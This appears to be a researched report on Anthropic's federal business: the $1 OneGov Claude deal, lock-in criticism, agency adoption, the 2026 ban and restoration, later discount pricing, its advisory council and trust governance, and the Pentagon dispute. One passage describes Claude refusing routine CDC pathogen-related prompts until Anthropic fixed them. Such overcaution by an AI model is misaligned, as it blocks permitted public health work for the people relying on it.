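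The best-known critic is Jessica Tillipman, who leads government procurement law studies at George Washington University. In a March 2026 paper, she called the $1 price a "nominal cost" that makes the deal look exciting and low risk, while the real costs come later. Her concern is habit rather than technical lock-in to one product. Staff build up projects, prompts and routines around a tool, and when the promotion ends the agency must either pay the new price or disrupt that work. She said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account. She also pointed out that federal procurement rules include a warning against below-cost entry prices for the same reason.

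Nobody at GSA disputed that prices would go up, and Smeltzer said they would "eventually increase." Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he did not expect renewals at $1, but did expect vendors to show agencies their usage, the cost of serving it and the margin they wanted. That information would help an agency judge whether a price is fair, but not refuse an unfair one, which was Tillipman's point. The better reply is that OneGov offered several competing models for almost nothing, so an agency could make vendors compete on price, but only if it kept two in use.

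The offers also put pressure on smaller competitors. A company without large investors can hardly give its product away to the whole government for a year, and employees who have learned on Claude or ChatGPT have less reason to try something else. When GSA listed the first three products, it said it welcomed all approved AI providers to the schedule, and Stanton repeated the invitation in 2026, but this is of limited use to a company that cannot match the price. Resellers worried that direct deals would bypass them. Stanton told them that agencies still needed their help with installation, integration and cybersecurity.

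### Which agencies used Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the clearest case of adoption under the offer. According to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, HHS made Claude for Government available to the whole department in December 2025, a couple of months after it rolled out ChatGPT. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports a pilot at the Office of Personnel Management, use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and a drive on Mars that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned with Claude's help. Court papers show that the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs also had Claude.

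Not all of this came from the $1 offer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had built Claude into its own chatbot, Elsa. In early 2026, an FDA employee spoke of 18 months of work, which would have begun a year before OneGov's Claude deal.

Neither GSA nor Anthropic has published a count of federal Claude users. Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products and that about 3.4 million people had access, but both figures cover every vendor, and the second counts people with access, not actual users. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the number of federal, state and local organizations using Claude at about 500. It also reports that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and usage across federal civilian agencies about twentyfold in a year. It gives no starting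 number for either increase, so these multiples show little about how widely Claude is used.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another part of HHS, had the best-documented trouble with Claude. The court record does not show which prompts the commercial model refused in 2025, but a public health agency has routine reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and commercial models tend to be cautious on that subject. Anthropic's fix took time, and in emails with the Pentagon that winter the company described the problem as "now almost resolved."

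The government's lawyers brought up the episode repeatedly in the lawsuit over the ban. Judge Lin gave it little weight, because nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the CDC disliked the solution. The episode is not evidence of sabotage, but a nearly free trial does let an agency discover such refusals without spending much.

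### Removal and return

On February 27, 2026, within hours of Trump's order, GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, a platform where agencies could test models from several companies for free. Edward Forst, GSA's administrator, said the agency rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security." Josh Gruenbaum, who then headed the Federal Acquisition Service, said the OneGov deal was terminated.

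Other agencies followed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The State Department told staff in a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. HHS employees lost access on Monday, March 2. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). The FDA began moving Elsa to Gemini. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its FDA work.

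Agencies were able to turn Claude off in a few days after the ban, so they were not completely dependent on it. But they did so on a president's order and without regard to the work they lost. An official weighing a price increase would be far more reluctant to give it up.

After Lin's March 26 injunction, GSA withdrew its announcement on April 3 and restored Anthropic to the position it held before February 27 (GSA, 2026). Claude returned to the schedule and to GSA's internal chat tool. Later that month, news reports in the court file described NASA deploying Mythos and the White House budget office preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

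GSA's April statement did not mention OneGov or the $1 price, but Carahsoft was still advertising the price on its *OneGov Initiative* page in June, with the original end date of August 10, 2026. That page alone is weak evidence that the deal was in force, since Carahsoft might have forgotten to update it. But Carahsoft later issued a new purchase guide with the same price and an end date of September 30, and on September 17 GSA moved the date to October 31 on its own OneGov site. These extensions indicate that the deal was in force.

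### From $1 to 40 percent off

On October 27, before the $1 offer's last expiry date, GSA and Anthropic announced a replacement with a 40 percent discount and no minimum purchase. Agencies now pay for the tokens they use, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own software. State, local, tribal and territorial governments can use it too.

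An agency that uses $1 million worth of Claude at list prices would now pay $600,000, where a year earlier it might have paid $1. OpenAI's new deal offers a larger discount, 50 percent until the end of 2028, but it applies to different list prices, so the deal may not be cheaper.

Anthropic estimated that governments would save $1 billion, and *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the figure. If that is 40 percent of the undiscounted price, the estimate implies $2.5 billion of usage at full price, for which governments would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. The announcement gives no period for the estimate, so it is closer to a sales forecast than to a measure of money saved.

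GSA likes usage pricing because the bill "scales with actual use." The analyst firm Gartner objects that costs are hard to predict because vendors reveal too little about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Barbaccia had hoped for prices an agency could trace back to its own usage, but by Gartner's account the billing is not transparent enough for that.

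On October 19, with the $1 offer due to end in 12 days and no successor announced, HHS gave notice that it would buy Claude without competition to keep its service running. According to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarizing, data analysis and administrative controls. Tillipman read this argument as an admission of dependence. She said that those are general chatbot services, and that avoiding the trouble of a switch is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

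Her argument is stronger. HHS defined its requirement as continuity of the Claude service it already had, which by definition no other company could supply. It had also rolled out ChatGPT to its staff before Claude, and it had cut off Claude in March when Trump told it to. In its defense, HHS intends the award to be limited and temporary, and plans to choose several AI suppliers through a competition afterward.

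## The advisory council and the debate over closer government ties

Fifteen days after it offered Claude to agencies for $1, Anthropic announced an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its members had run, funded or advised the agencies Anthropic wanted to work with.

Anthropic (2025) said council members would help it find and develop uses of AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They would also help it build partnerships with government and support industry standards that encourage a "race to the top," in which companies compete to be more responsible.

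The council advises Anthropic but was not given power to approve contracts, change the usage policy or stop a deployment. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* reported that the council would shape standards for "security, ethics and compliance," but Anthropic's own description mentions neither ethics nor compliance. Anthropic refers there to "responsible" applications but does not ask members to advise on which government work the company should turn down.

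### The first members

Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists the members' careers, which the table condenses.

| Member | Main former post | Party or administration |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri | Republican |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Obama, Biden |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Republican Senate staff |
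| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Obama, Biden |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | First Trump |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Republican House staff, first Trump |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Biden |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer | Democratic Senate staff |
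| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency | Career civil servant |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | First Trump |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana, chair of the defense spending subcommittee | Democrat |

Five members come from the Republican side and five from the Democratic side, and Luber spent 38 years as a civil servant.

Some council members had other interests in the same market. Shanahan sat on the boards of Leidos, a large government technology contractor, and CAE, which trains military and civilian pilots. Blunt was a director of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company. Directors owe loyalty to their own companies, and a contractor like Leidos could be Anthropic's customer, partner or competitor for the same job. Their advice on which defense products to build could therefore favor another company, though there is no evidence that it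 did.

Hodges and Kuiken served on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Anthropic lobbies for strict limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. It says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests its position isn't purely selfish. But chip limits also hold back its Chinese competitors, so readers of the commission's advice on chips would want to know that two commissioners also advise Anthropic.

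Organizations usually manage such overlaps by making advisers disclose their interests and stay out of certain discussions. Anthropic does not appear to have published such rules for the council, though it may well have private ones. It also does not appear to have said whether it pays members or gives them shares.

### Fontaine's second role

Anthropic has published more about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that selects members of its board and advises the company on its public-benefit mission. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not make its directors answerable to the public. The company therefore gave five trustees a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets them elect directors.

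Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. When Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. The Trust's governing agreement is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, criticized that secrecy because the Trust can fill board seats and block important company decisions.

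The Trust's control of the board was also less secure than it looked. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust had four of the seven board seats, but one of those was empty that October. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors held the other three. The board could therefore split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would then cast the deciding vote.

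Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined the Trust in June 2025 and the council that August. As a trustee he helps choose the directors who must restrain Anthropic if its business conflicts with its mission, while on the council he helps the company find more national security work. If the board had to decide whether a defense project fit the mission, Fontaine might have helped develop the project and choose the directors judging it. Anthropic disclosed both roles, and one trustee cannot elect a director alone. But the council's pay rules are unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether he receives a second income from the company he helps oversee.

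The Trust's membership has since moved toward government and security. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, had finished their terms. The Trust was joined by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs, the newest trustee, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defense and technology. In October 2026, the four trustees were Stubbs, Fontaine, Bernanke and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization.

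*Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), an opinion essay in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, treats Fontaine's seat as a sign that Anthropic, the effective altruism movement and the national security establishment are merging. But his seat is weak evidence that the security establishment controls Anthropic, because he was already a trustee when the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

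Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments. A trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a personal reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the rules on equity and pay do not remove that reason. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a motive. Anthropic announced the move and said the Trust would choose his successor in the usual way.

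### The council during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic promised in August 2025 to name more council members "in the coming months," but it does not appear to have named any. There is also no public sign that the council took a position on the 2026 dispute, or that any member tried to mediate. Several members were well placed to help and may have done so in private. Shanahan had been acting defense secretary, the job Hegseth held during the dispute, and Fonzone had led the office that gives the executive branch legal advice.

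Other former officials did so publicly. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) names seven people who joined a March brief by former national security officials. None of the seven sits on the council. In October, 17 former officials urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) names among them Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, who are not council members either. The group argued that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal justification. It also said the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a tool for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use one lawfully.

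### Why Anthropic wanted the work, and why others worried

Amodei's main argument for government work is that democracies need the best AI because their rivals will use it too. When Fontaine joined the Trust, Anthropic quoted Amodei as calling democratic leadership in responsible AI "essential for both global security and the common good." In February 2026, he went further in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries."

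The "race to the top" is a separate argument for closer ties. A company that sells to the government can write safeguards into its products and contracts, and if customers come to expect them, other vendors will have to offer the same. It would not have this influence if it stayed out. The argument depends on customers valuing the safeguards, or at least tolerating them.

Anthropic also had a commercial motive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way of "locking in" a place in a lucrative market. Anthropic's *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)* is a job advertisement for someone to manage revenue targets and sales quotas for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It is undated, but its use of "Department of War" places it in September 2025 or later. A company can believe in defending democracies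 and also want the revenue, but once its sales team has quotas, turning a customer down makes those quotas harder for some employees to meet.

Critics concerned with AI safety worry that government money will gradually weaken a company's limits in this way. They also fear an arms race. If the US military adopts AI quickly, China has more reason to hurry, and both may then use systems that nobody has tested properly. Amodei answers that autocracies will build military AI whatever American companies do. The disagreement is largely about whether Chinese decisions depend on American ones, which Anthropic's dealings with Washington can't settle.

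Civil liberties groups worry mainly about what the government might do with the product. Amodei gave the example that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them. A vendor's ban on such uses offers some protection, but only while the vendor keeps it in the contract and the government keeps buying from that vendor. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology later supported Anthropic's ban in court.

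### Friction with the White House in 2025

Trump administration officials instead complained that Anthropic's limits were too strict. Three weeks after the council's launch, Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* that the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Its policy banned domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude.

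Two senior officials, whom Semafor did not name, suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules according to its politics and worded them vaguely so that it could interpret them broadly. One said the company was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement does its job. They also said that in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor that Anthropic refused had no good alternative.

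The complaint about vagueness was the best supported. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, whereas OpenAI's banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," which implies that authorized monitoring is allowed. The officials gave less support for the charge of political bias. The report gives no example of Anthropic allowing a friendlier customer to do what it refused these contractors, and it says the policy had long been in effect.

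Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office, whose buyers don't have to worry about whether they use Excel to count weapons or pencils. The comparison explains why procurement officials found the limits strange. It works less well for surveillance, because Excel can't read millions of records by itself and flag people who look suspicious. Albergotti also predicted that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business.

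In October the dispute shifted to regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" in a post on X. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on October 14 that the company was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He meant that Anthropic was scaring the public into supporting rules that would hurt its competitors.

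In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published a week later, Amodei (2025) defended the company by citing all three of the summer's steps and noting that the council "includes senior former Trump administration officials." The steps showed that Anthropic was willing to work with the administration, but they did not answer Sacks's charge, which was about regulation. Amodei's better reply was that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so it would not burden the startups that Sacks saw as the victims.

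On December 4, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington. A company spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Anthropic's leaders also met with the Pentagon that day, a meeting that Emil Michael later held against the company.

### The arguments against the 2026 record

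Critics who expected Anthropic's limits to weaken have good evidence. In negotiations that winter, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. In September 2025, Albergotti reported that its policies still prohibited using Claude to make weapons. By February, Amodei was calling partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy." He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" too, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He objected to them mainly because current AI isn't good enough, so his objection could disappear as the technology improves.

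Money alone is a poor explanation for why Anthropic gave ground. Amodei put the company's revenue in October 2025 at $7 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, the $100 million a year would have been about 1.4 percent of that revenue. Anthropic more likely gave ground because it wanted to stay in military work, which Amodei believed in, and because the Pentagon was threatening the company.

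Anthropic's best evidence is that it kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare when dropping them would have ended the dispute. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September 2026 that 90 percent of the department's classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). He had an interest in showing that the department could manage without Claude, but even a somewhat lower figure would mean Anthropic had lost most of the position it had built since 2024.

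That was a heavy loss for Anthropic's defense business but a much smaller one for the company as a whole. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, less than three months after Hegseth's order, Kahn reported. The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up a prestigious customer over two principles. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a customer provided a third of its revenue.

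The "race to the top" has gone badly at the Pentagon. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms from every AI vendor, and OpenAI made its own deal as Anthropic's collapsed. Anthropic had more success persuading people outside the government. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* found that the tech workers, former military officials, free speech advocates and legal scholars who filed briefs in the California case overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. Their support has not changed the Pentagon's contract requirements.

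Anthropic's early work may even have helped vendors with fewer limits. Claude was the first leading model on the government's classified networks, and Amodei wrote in February that his two bans had not, to his knowledge, slowed the military's adoption of it. He meant this as reassurance, but someone worried about an arms race could read it as an admission that Anthropic had sped up military use of AI. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted agreements of the same size in 2025, so the Pentagon would probably have adopted these tools anyway, though perhaps somewhat later.

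The officials' complaint about vendor control was reasonable in September 2025, when some contractors had no other leading model they could use for top secret work. A year later, if the 90 percent figure is roughly right, the Pentagon had replaced Claude in most of its classified work. A supplier can't veto much once its customer has alternatives, so buying from several vendors would have dealt with much of the problem without the supply chain risk designation. The administration also no longer agreed on how to treat Anthropic. On September 3, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described it as "not entirely aligned" on the company, after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prompted the Pentagon to restate its position.
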